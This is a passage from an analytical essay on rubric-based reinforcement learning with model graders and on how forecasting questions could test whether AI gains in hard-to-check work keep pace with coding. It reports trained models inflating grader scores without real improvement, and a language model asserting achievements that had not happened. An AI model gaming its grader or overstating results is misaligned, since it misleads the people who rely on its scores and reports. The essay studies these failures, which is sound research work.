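Xia and colleagues' remedy had the best result. It raised the peak as well as the late scores, from 70.8 to 74.3 in chat. It also raised late scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science benchmark, from 40.7% to 49.7%. GPQA has an answer key, so the model can't have gained points there by persuading a grader, although a nine-point difference on 198 questions is not conclusive. But in chat, a reward model of people's overall preferences, with no rubric, did better than any of the pure rubric methods. Adding the rubric to it gained another 2.5 points.

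### Training that kept improving

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a counterexample to the pattern of a peak and a fall. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. The grader compares two stories on one criterion at a time instead of giving marks, and a story's reward depends on how many of the others it beats. Every 100 steps the researchers add a criterion and give it half of the total weight, so the target changes before the model has learned to exploit it.

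After 1,300 steps, GPT-5.2 judged the trained model's stories better than the original's about 75% of the time. With ordinary rubric training, the win rate levelled off early, between 55% and 65%. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the method raised the score by 25% on the physicians' agreed criteria, where ordinary rubric training did badly in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

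This is good evidence that training with a fixed grader doesn't have to plateau early, and it didn't require a stronger model. But the human readers only compared the finished model with the original. Only GPT-5.2 measured progress in between, so the human result would look the same if the stories had stopped improving at step 400. Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, in which experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals, has the same limitation. Fixed graders may also work unusually well for fiction. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, writing was the only one of four fields where ordinary rubric training raised quality on the separate criteria.

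*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes another run, on rewriting search queries, in which the training reward and outside judges' scores rose together. The researchers used a rubric only after checking that it ranked rewrites as experts did and that its scores tracked how useful the search results were. The second check relied on quick feedback that few hard-to-check tasks provide.

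### Who checks the stronger grader

Nearly all the evidence that quality fell comes from other models' judgments. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three judges with experts, and the judges' macro-F1 was between 79 and 81 in both fields. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training graders, scored 80. By this measure the "stronger" judges agreed with experts no better than the grader they were checking, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that they rejected was probably deserved.

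Strong judges can also reach opposite verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two of them to compare science answers from before and after rubric training, without a rubric. Among the pairs where each judge gave a clear verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it 90% of the time. At least one judge must be badly wrong about what a scientist would prefer, and we can't tell which without asking scientists. The result in medicine is more believable because both judges preferred the untrained model.

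The models in these experiments have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and the leading developers publish little about their graders. It's hard to know which way this biases the results. A developer can use a far better grader than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. But its best grader is roughly as capable as the model in training, whereas GPT-OSS-120B was much more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model it trained. Motwani and colleagues' result suggests that a grader doesn't need to be that much more capable, at least for stories by a small model.

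A developer with no stronger grader could still detect some of the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model in training write answers with the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises while the model is really learning to do what the rubric describes. In every run it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three judges' scores, whereas the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use this check to decide when to stop training, but it can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because the rubric is its standard.

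### Two questions to post

For the first question, experts judge progress late in training, as GPT-5.2 did for the fiction model. They compare the finished model's work with work from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through the run. They use the first checkpoint where the training grader's score had completed 80% of its total rise, because most of the easy gains are over by then. The run must last at least 1,000 steps, because in the experiments above quality usually rose for the first 200 steps whatever happened later.

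| Field | Expert ratings late in rubric training |
|---|---|
| Question | In the largest qualifying study, will experts prefer the final model's work to the earlier checkpoint's in at least 55% of blind comparisons, in each of at least two hard-to-check fields? |
| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | A paper or developer's report, public by the closing date, with at least 780 independent comparisons per field. Ties count as half a win, and the model trains only on rubric rewards between the two checkpoints |
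| Fallback | The largest qualifying study in each field, if no single study covers two |
| Voiding | No qualifying results in two fields by the closing date |
| Widening view | 70%, inferred |
| Stall view | 30%, inferred |

The 30% allows for publication bias and for the possibility that small models keep improving for a while under a frontier grader even if frontier models can't. A reader who starts at even odds would move to 70% confidence in the widening view after a yes and to 30% after a no.

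The question may well end up void, because human grading alone would cost about $134,000 for two fields at GDPval's cost per comparison, and these studies have so far relied on models to track quality during training. A question about whether model judges would detect a late rise would be much more likely to resolve, but the disagreement over the science answers shows that the result might mean little.

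The second question is whether a model grader can predict an expert's preference as well as another expert can. Results so far are mixed. GDPval's grader fell short, and so did DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HealthBench, where its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 between physicians. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert on 68% of comparisons between AI-written research reports, while two experts agreed with each other on only 58%. When experts agree that rarely, even a perfect judge would match an individual expert only about 70% of the time, so GPT-5.5 was close to the maximum. However, the study used only ten pairs of reports, and GPT-5.5's true agreement rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

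Both answers in each pair should come from the same model, late in rubric training, in response to the same prompt. Otherwise, as with GDPval, a grader could score well by always picking the side that usually wins. A grader's reward is useful only if the grader can tell such answers apart.

The grader should also see each pair in both orders. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research ideas, ten of the eleven model judges gave the same verdict 71% to 93% of the time when the order was swapped, while GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time.

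| Field | Model grader against a second expert |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the model grader agree with an individual expert at least as often as two experts agree with each other? |
| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | A study published by 31 March 2028, with at least 780 pairs of answers from two or more hard-to-check fields and two blind experts per pair. The grader is the strongest publicly available model on the closing date from a developer other than the trained model's. It sees what the experts see, without a rubric |
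| Fallback | Any study under the same rules that uses a different frontier model as the grader |
| Voiding | No qualifying study by the deadline |
| Widening view | 75%, inferred |
| Stall view | 35%, inferred |

If the grader's verdict changes with the order, it counts as half an agreement. The probability of a yes is 35% even under the stall view, because experts often disagree with one another and so set a low bar. A yes would therefore raise a reader who starts at 50% confidence in the widening view only to 68%, and a no would lower them to 28%. A grader that predicts an expert's judgments less well than another expert does is unlikely to teach a model what experts value.

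## What forecasting platforms ask now, and how past forecasts fared

The ten questions drafted in the last five sections can each be settled only if someone runs a study. Most existing forecast questions instead use numbers that companies, benchmark owners or statistics offices publish anyway. This makes them cheap to settle, but it also skews them toward work that a program can check, where the widening view and the stall view lead to similar predictions.

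### What the existing questions cover

The largest regular survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, each monthly survey goes to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The surveys will continue through 2028.

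*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on LEAP's first three waves, covers 18 questions. Many are about adoption and money, such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030. At least two are about easily checked work: whether AI will saturate FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and whether it will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Three are about how LEAP's panelists will vote in a later survey.

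AI Digest, a website about AI progress, runs a yearly survey that anyone can take. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes this year's edition, which closed on 25 January and covered benchmark scores, revenue, uplift (how much faster people work with AI) and public opinion. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, hosts copies of the survey's questions.

The table counts the questions in these sets, a Metaculus question about benchmark scores, and ten milestones that Ajeya Cotra forecast in January.

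| Question set | Questions | Settled by a program or proof | Settled by people's judgment | Settled some other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, first three waves | 18 | At least 2 | 3, by the panel's own vote | Up to 13, many from adoption and economic data |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 11 | 5 | 4, by OpenAI's risk ratings of its own models | 2, by revenue and a poll |
| Five AI Digest questions for 2026, on Manifold | 5 | 4 | 1, by human evaluators | 0 |
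| Metaculus benchmark question | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1, by a composite index |
| Cotra's milestones for 2026 | 10 | 3 | 5, by Cotra | 2, by real events |

Thirteen of the 48 questions depend on someone's judgment, and in twelve of those the judge is OpenAI, the LEAP panel or Cotra. In the other, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, people compare a model's work with a person's on the same project. The index is a benchmark of remote work from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. This is the closest existing question to the ones needed for this dispute, but it measures only the level of performance, not whether that level is rising as fast as it is in coding.

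The other four copies, all on Manifold, rely on automatic scoring or known answers. *What will be the best GSOBench score by Dec 31, 2026?* is about speeding up code, and an attempt counts only if it achieves at least 95% of the human speed-up and passes every test. *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses a line fitted through a year of record-setting models, so one noisy estimate in December can't determine the result. In *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the person resolving the question may adjust the scores if Epoch AI changes its scale. *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* is about research and engineering bottlenecks and resolves as ambiguous if OpenAI publishes no results this year.

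| Outcome by the end of 2026 | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best Remote Labor Index score | About 30% | 7 February 2026 |
| METR doubling time | About 3.9 months | 8 March 2026 |
| Best GSOBench score | About 66% | 8 March 2026 |
| Highest Epoch Capabilities Index score | About 172 | 25 March 2026 |
| Best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score | About 39% | 9 May 2026 |
| METR horizon above 20 hours | 96% likely | Mid-June 2026 |
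| FrontierMath Tier 4 score of 80% or more | 98.9% likely | Mid-June 2026 |

The first five figures are medians interpolated from the prices of ranges, and the last two come from Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025). All the figures predate this autumn's models, so they show what traders expected then, not today's odds. Only 20 people had traded on the Remote Labor Index question and 12 on GSOBench, so one confident trader could have moved either price a lot.

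The 143 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* expected the top scores before September to be 91 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 87.4 on OSWorld Verified, a test of computer use. Metaculus annulled the part about FrontierMath Tier 4, so a question can fail to resolve even when scoring is automatic.

Among current forecasts, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* comes closest to predicting real-world consequences. Its forecasters expect US employment to rise 1% by 2027 and fall 4% by 2035. The hub's typical question had 27 active forecasters on 5 December 2026. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gave a forecast decline of 17.2% by 2035 for the occupations most exposed to AI. If graders made it possible to train AI on legal and editorial work, employment figures should eventually reflect it. But employment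 also depends on adoption, regulation and the business cycle, and the effect would take far too long to appear to settle a dispute about 2028.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Epoch AI reviewed AI Digest's survey for 2025, which 421 people answered. The median forecasts for the five benchmarks were mostly good. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems where 1 is the level of a human expert, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached 80.9%. They underestimated the results on OSWorld (forecast 60%, result 72.6%) and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% and 82%).

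In log-odds, the forecast errors were 0.57 on OSWorld, 0.55 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.03 on Cybench. Even a good forecast of one benchmark can therefore miss by more than 0.5, the smallest coding gain for which the relative progress ratio is meaningful. That is a reason to measure the coding gain in the same study as the writing or medical gain instead of assuming that it will follow the trend.

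Forecasts of real-world consequences did worse. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. One of the four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings never resolved because it covered persuasion, a category OpenAI dropped from its framework.

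Epoch's reviewer concludes that forecasters were mostly right about benchmark scores and had mixed results elsewhere. No question was about expert-rated quality, so these results can't settle the present dispute. It is more informative that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. According to the reviewer, this is because someone can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. The widening and stall views disagree over roughly the same point, whether benchmarks are a good guide to general ability, and questions about benchmark scores don't test it.

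Part of the miss on revenue may have come from an outdated baseline in the question. AI Digest gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. With a better figure of about $6.4 billion, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have said $19.2 billion instead of $14.1 billion. That would still have been far too low. To avoid the same problem, questions about win-or-tie rates should give the starting rate, its date and the model that achieved it.

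### Later forecasts of easily checked work were too low

LEAP's panelists have repeatedly underestimated progress on coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

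The apparent five-year error is uncertain because, as a reader of the post pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five problems from a set of only 15. With so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

A similar thing happened with time horizons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

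The median expert in the same survey gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2030. METR estimates that time horizons have lately doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would have passed eight hours about five months after the Mythos measurement.

Traders on Manifold were also slow to expect long time horizons. On 7 February, traders in *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) put the chance of a horizon of 24 hours or more by the end of August at 5%. Four months later, traders were nearly certain that the horizon would exceed 20 hours by the end of the year.

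The biggest misses were in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A proof made with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In the first waves, only 23% of experts expected FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030, but Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

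These misses are all in the same direction, and they all concern work that a program or proof checker can grade. There is no comparable record for legal memos, treatment plans or research proposals because nobody asked forecasters about them.

### Cotra's ten milestones

Cotra's January forecasts cover a wider range of work. They include a METR horizon of 24 hours, which Cotra had abandoned as too conservative by March, and an easy and a hard milestone in each of five areas. Cotra gave the easy milestones about an 80% chance by the end of 2026 and the hard ones about 20%. Cotra scored all ten as of 13 August in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

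| Area | Easy milestone (80%) | By 13 August | Hard milestone (20%) | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
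| Game design | Make a decent two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a much longer or better game, comparable with named favourites | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video with a plot | Close | Make a film over ten minutes long that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Event planning | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a 100-guest wedding | Far off |

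Cotra judged that mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, games were a bit ahead, and video and event planning were roughly on track. Overall, milestones seemed to be arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, though this is an impression from a small sample. Cotra had expected about four easy milestones and one hard one by December, and had seen three easy ones and arguably one hard one by mid-August.

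The ambiguous milestone shows how success in easily checked work can hide a weakness in work that is harder to check. By then, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. But several people told Cotra that agents could not explain the research well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mostly of the mathematics and so counted the milestone as beaten in spirit, but added that the writing might still leave it unmet at the end of the year.

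Cotra also used two language models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, to help decide what had happened. Fable first answered that a model had already made the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the best were simple scenes such as fish swimming around. Fable also answered that an AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra sided with Sol. Fable's answers are a small example of a model giving credit for something that wasn't there, as the training graders did in the rubric experiments.

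### Why easy questions favour one side

Cotra notes in a footnote that these milestones were chosen partly because they are easy to specify, which also makes them disproportionately easier for AI. As with benchmarks, a condition clear enough to settle a forecast question is often clear enough to use as a training reward. So a list of good forecast questions will contain a larger share of trainable tasks than the work people want done.

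Suppose 30% of the tasks people care about are easy to specify, and by 2028 AI can do 80% of those and 30% of the rest. It can then do 45% of all the tasks. If 80% of the questions on a forecasting platform are about tasks that are easy to specify, AI will succeed on 70% of the platform's questions. A reader who took that figure as a measure of AI progress in general would overestimate it by 25 percentage points. The reader would probably also treat it as evidence for the widening view, although the stall view predicts the same success on easily checked work.

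It's fairly easy to check whether a wedding's cake arrived and its guests came, so the lack of AI-planned weddings doesn't clearly show that grading is the obstacle. Cotra attributes this lack to weak reliability and judgment. Another plausible cause is that a model can't reset a wedding and try again, or practise on a thousand of them, so weddings fail two of Karpathy's three conditions even if the results can be judged well.

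The same selection happens when people score their own past predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead on a major leaderboard. It counted this as a hit because Kimi K3 came first on one board for web development, but noted that this wasn't overall supremacy. The report had also predicted that a film made largely with AI would win major audience praise and provoke a backlash. A short film won a festival's public vote and a cinema chain then declined to show it, but the report couldn't establish broad acclaim. The prediction about audience praise was harder to score than the leaderboard one, although it is closer to what a viewer would want to know.

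Adding judged questions to the list is the obvious remedy. Their wording needs more care, as LEAP's own scenario question shows.

### When a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the white paper originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

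A forecast that 23% of a panel will vote for something isn't a 23% chance that it will happen, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with an example. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 90% of the panel will recognise it if it comes, and that 20% of the panel will say "rapid" even if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is

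0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The Institute scores answers by squared error, so the expert should answer 36%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 20%. The same belief can therefore be correctly reported as three different numbers.

Respondents may not have worked any of this out. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about the chance of rapid progress. titotal thinks the results need a permanent caveat because nobody knows which question each person answered.

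The Institute corrected the white paper, but it had a reason for the odd wording. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct question impossible to score, whereas votes can be counted. Ezra Karger of the Institute also argued that the panel is more trustworthy than any one member, who might insist on "rapid" whatever happens. But the same answer could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel will judge correctly, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggests also asking for the direct probability, without scoring it, and asking separately how the panel will vote if progress really is rapid.

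A reader of the post also objected that even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, which the reader thought very unlikely. Panelists had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less than that still had to predict votes for "slow". A set of scenarios should include an option for people who expect less than the slowest one describes.

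The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists give a 14% chance that AI progress in 2030 will most closely match a rapid scenario. That survey and LEAP asked for different quantities, so the gap between this 14% and LEAP's 23% doesn't show that economists are more sceptical than AI experts.

The questions drafted here could cause the same confusion. The widening view's 60% for the editors' question is the probability that editors will rate the model's work as equal or better at least half the time, not the share of pieces they will prefer. A platform should ask for the probability and the expected share in separate boxes. For the review panel on research proposals, it should also ask for an unscored opinion on whether the model's ideas will actually be better, since some people will expect models to win over the panel with weak ideas.

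### A bet with its terms written down

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet agreed on X in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will be at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it won't.

The document specifies the exact US Bureau of Economic Analysis data series and closes several loopholes. Growth counts only relative to the earlier peak, so a rebound from a deep recession can't win the bet. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the Bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet.

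If the Bureau abandons the series or the parties disagree, a neutral arbiter decides. But the parties put off choosing the arbiter, so in a dispute over the result they could first disagree about who should judge it. There is also no escrow, so each side relies on the other's reputation.

The rule for close calls is worth copying. Measured ratios of 0.74 and 0.76 resolve a question in opposite ways, although the margin of error is many times larger than the difference between them. For a ratio between 0.70 and 0.80, the rules could require the researchers to collect a second batch of comparisons of the same size and pool the two, which would reduce the margin of error by about 30%. This rule has to be in place before the opening date, so that people can't ask for more data just because they dislike the first result.

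At 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%, so the agreement shows only that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other below it. The bet also barely tests the dispute about graders. Suppose explosive growth has a 25% chance under the widening view and a 3% chance under the stall view, and a reader thinks the two views are equally likely. The most likely result is a no, seven years from now, which would lower the reader's confidence in the widening view only to 44%.

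### Paying for the answer

Platforms are used to paying for forecasts. Metaculus' spring contest for forecasting bots had a $50,000 prize pool, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions as a human benchmark (*FutureEval Spring Results*, 2026). When experts must resolve the questions, the expensive part is determining the answers. By the estimates in earlier sections, expert comparisons would cost about $67,000 per model and field at GDPval's rates, and a study that carries out competing research proposals would cost about $600,000.

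*Long list of AI questions* separates questions that a forecasting tournament could use from those that nobody could resolve with a reasonable amount of effort, and calls the boundary fairly arbitrary. It recommends that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, use the questions for both forecasting and research. What counts as reasonable effort depends on the budget, so a funder who pays for a panel to resolve a question can make it usable in a tournament.

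A practical arrangement would have different organisations fund the study, run it and rule on the result. A philanthropic or government funder would commit the money before the opening date. A university group or an evaluation organisation would recruit the experts and publish the results, whatever they are. Metaculus or Manifold would host the question. Developers could contribute to the fund but would have no say over the design and no right to edit the report. LEAP could add forecasts from its panel, since its waves run through 2028. The panel is made up of AI researchers, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, so it should leave judging the memos to lawyers.

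A platform can open a market on the panel's result even if no one has funded the panel yet. Traders bet on whether the ratio will be 0.75 or higher, and if no qualifying study appears by the deadline, the platform cancels every trade and returns the stakes. The price then estimates the chance that the ratio will be that high if the study happens, and a funder can see which questions the camps disagree about before spending anything.

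Conditional markets share the bias that affects voided questions, because a panel may be more likely to go ahead when the answer would be yes. If it is three times as likely to go ahead in that case as when the answer would be no, a well-informed conditional market will trade at 75% when the unconditional chance of yes is 50%.

A lottery removes this problem. The funder announces ten questions, commits enough money for three, and draws the three at random after the closing date. Forecasters have a reason to take all ten seriously because any of them may resolve, and the platform can multiply payouts by 10/3 to make up for the lower chance. Because the draw is independent of the answers, each conditional price estimates the unconditional probability. At $150,000 a panel, the programme costs $450,000 instead of $1.5 million, but seven questions never resolve.

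A crowd price also doesn't show whether traders disagree. A price of 45% could mean that everyone expects 45%, or that half the traders hold the widening view and expect 65% while the other half expect 25%. The question is worth putting to a panel only in the second case. Forecasters should state which view they favour before they answer, and the platform should publish each group's median separately. Twenty named people from each camp would be more useful for this purpose than several hundred anonymous traders.

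Real-money markets, by contrast, can attract a lot of money and attention. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions $6 million staked by several thousand people on one question about Iran's leadership, and argues that insider trading is bad for traders but makes prices more accurate. In a market on an expert panel's result, the insiders would include the people running the panel. Someone who knew the result and had bet against it could delay publication past the deadline and void the question. Real-money trading should not open until the researchers, the jury and their employers have agreed not to trade.

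The last piece is a named jury for cases the rules don't foresee. AI Digest gives one person, Eli Lifland, final judgment on its 2026 questions. Lifland also handled the 2025 resolutions, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard that year. Where the camps distrust each other, three jurors would be better. Each side would choose one, those two would choose the third, and all three would be named before the opening date. They should decide only whether a study meets the published conditions, and give their reasons in writing. If they also ruled on which memos were better, forecasters would have to predict the jurors' taste, which is the problem LEAP had with its panel.

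### When developers train for the test

Posting a forecasting question about a benchmark draws attention to it, and developers may respond by training for it. Developers trained for SWE-bench Verified without prompting from forecasters. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic often puts the benchmark first in its model announcements and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Several forecasters cited this as a reason to expect fast progress, but the final score was below their median forecast.

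Under a clause in AI Digest's questions, the resolver adjusts or disqualifies a score if there is evidence that training-data contamination raised it substantially. This evidence is hard to get because developers rarely publish what they train on.

For hard-to-check work, the clause should cover only practice on the test's own tasks, because improvement from rubric training on similar work should count. A harder case falls between the two, where a developer learns what a particular pool of graders likes and trains for that. The model would win more comparisons on the test but might be no better for anyone else.

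Even moderate contamination can change how a question resolves. Suppose the true rate rises from 50% to 80% in coding and from 50% to 65% in writing, a relative progress ratio of 0.45. If familiar tasks raise the measured writing rate to 75%, the ratio becomes 0.79 and the question resolves as yes. Contaminated coding tasks would lower the ratio, making writing look further behind than it is.

The best protection is to write the tasks after the models are released. The question can set the occupations, grading rules and length of the brief in advance, and the researchers can commission the tasks after the closing date and keep them private until grading ends. The lottery also helps, because a developer who doesn't know which three of ten fields will get a panel would have to train for all ten. That would be roughly what the widening view predicts, so if experts then preferred its models'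 work on fresh tasks, a yes would be fair.
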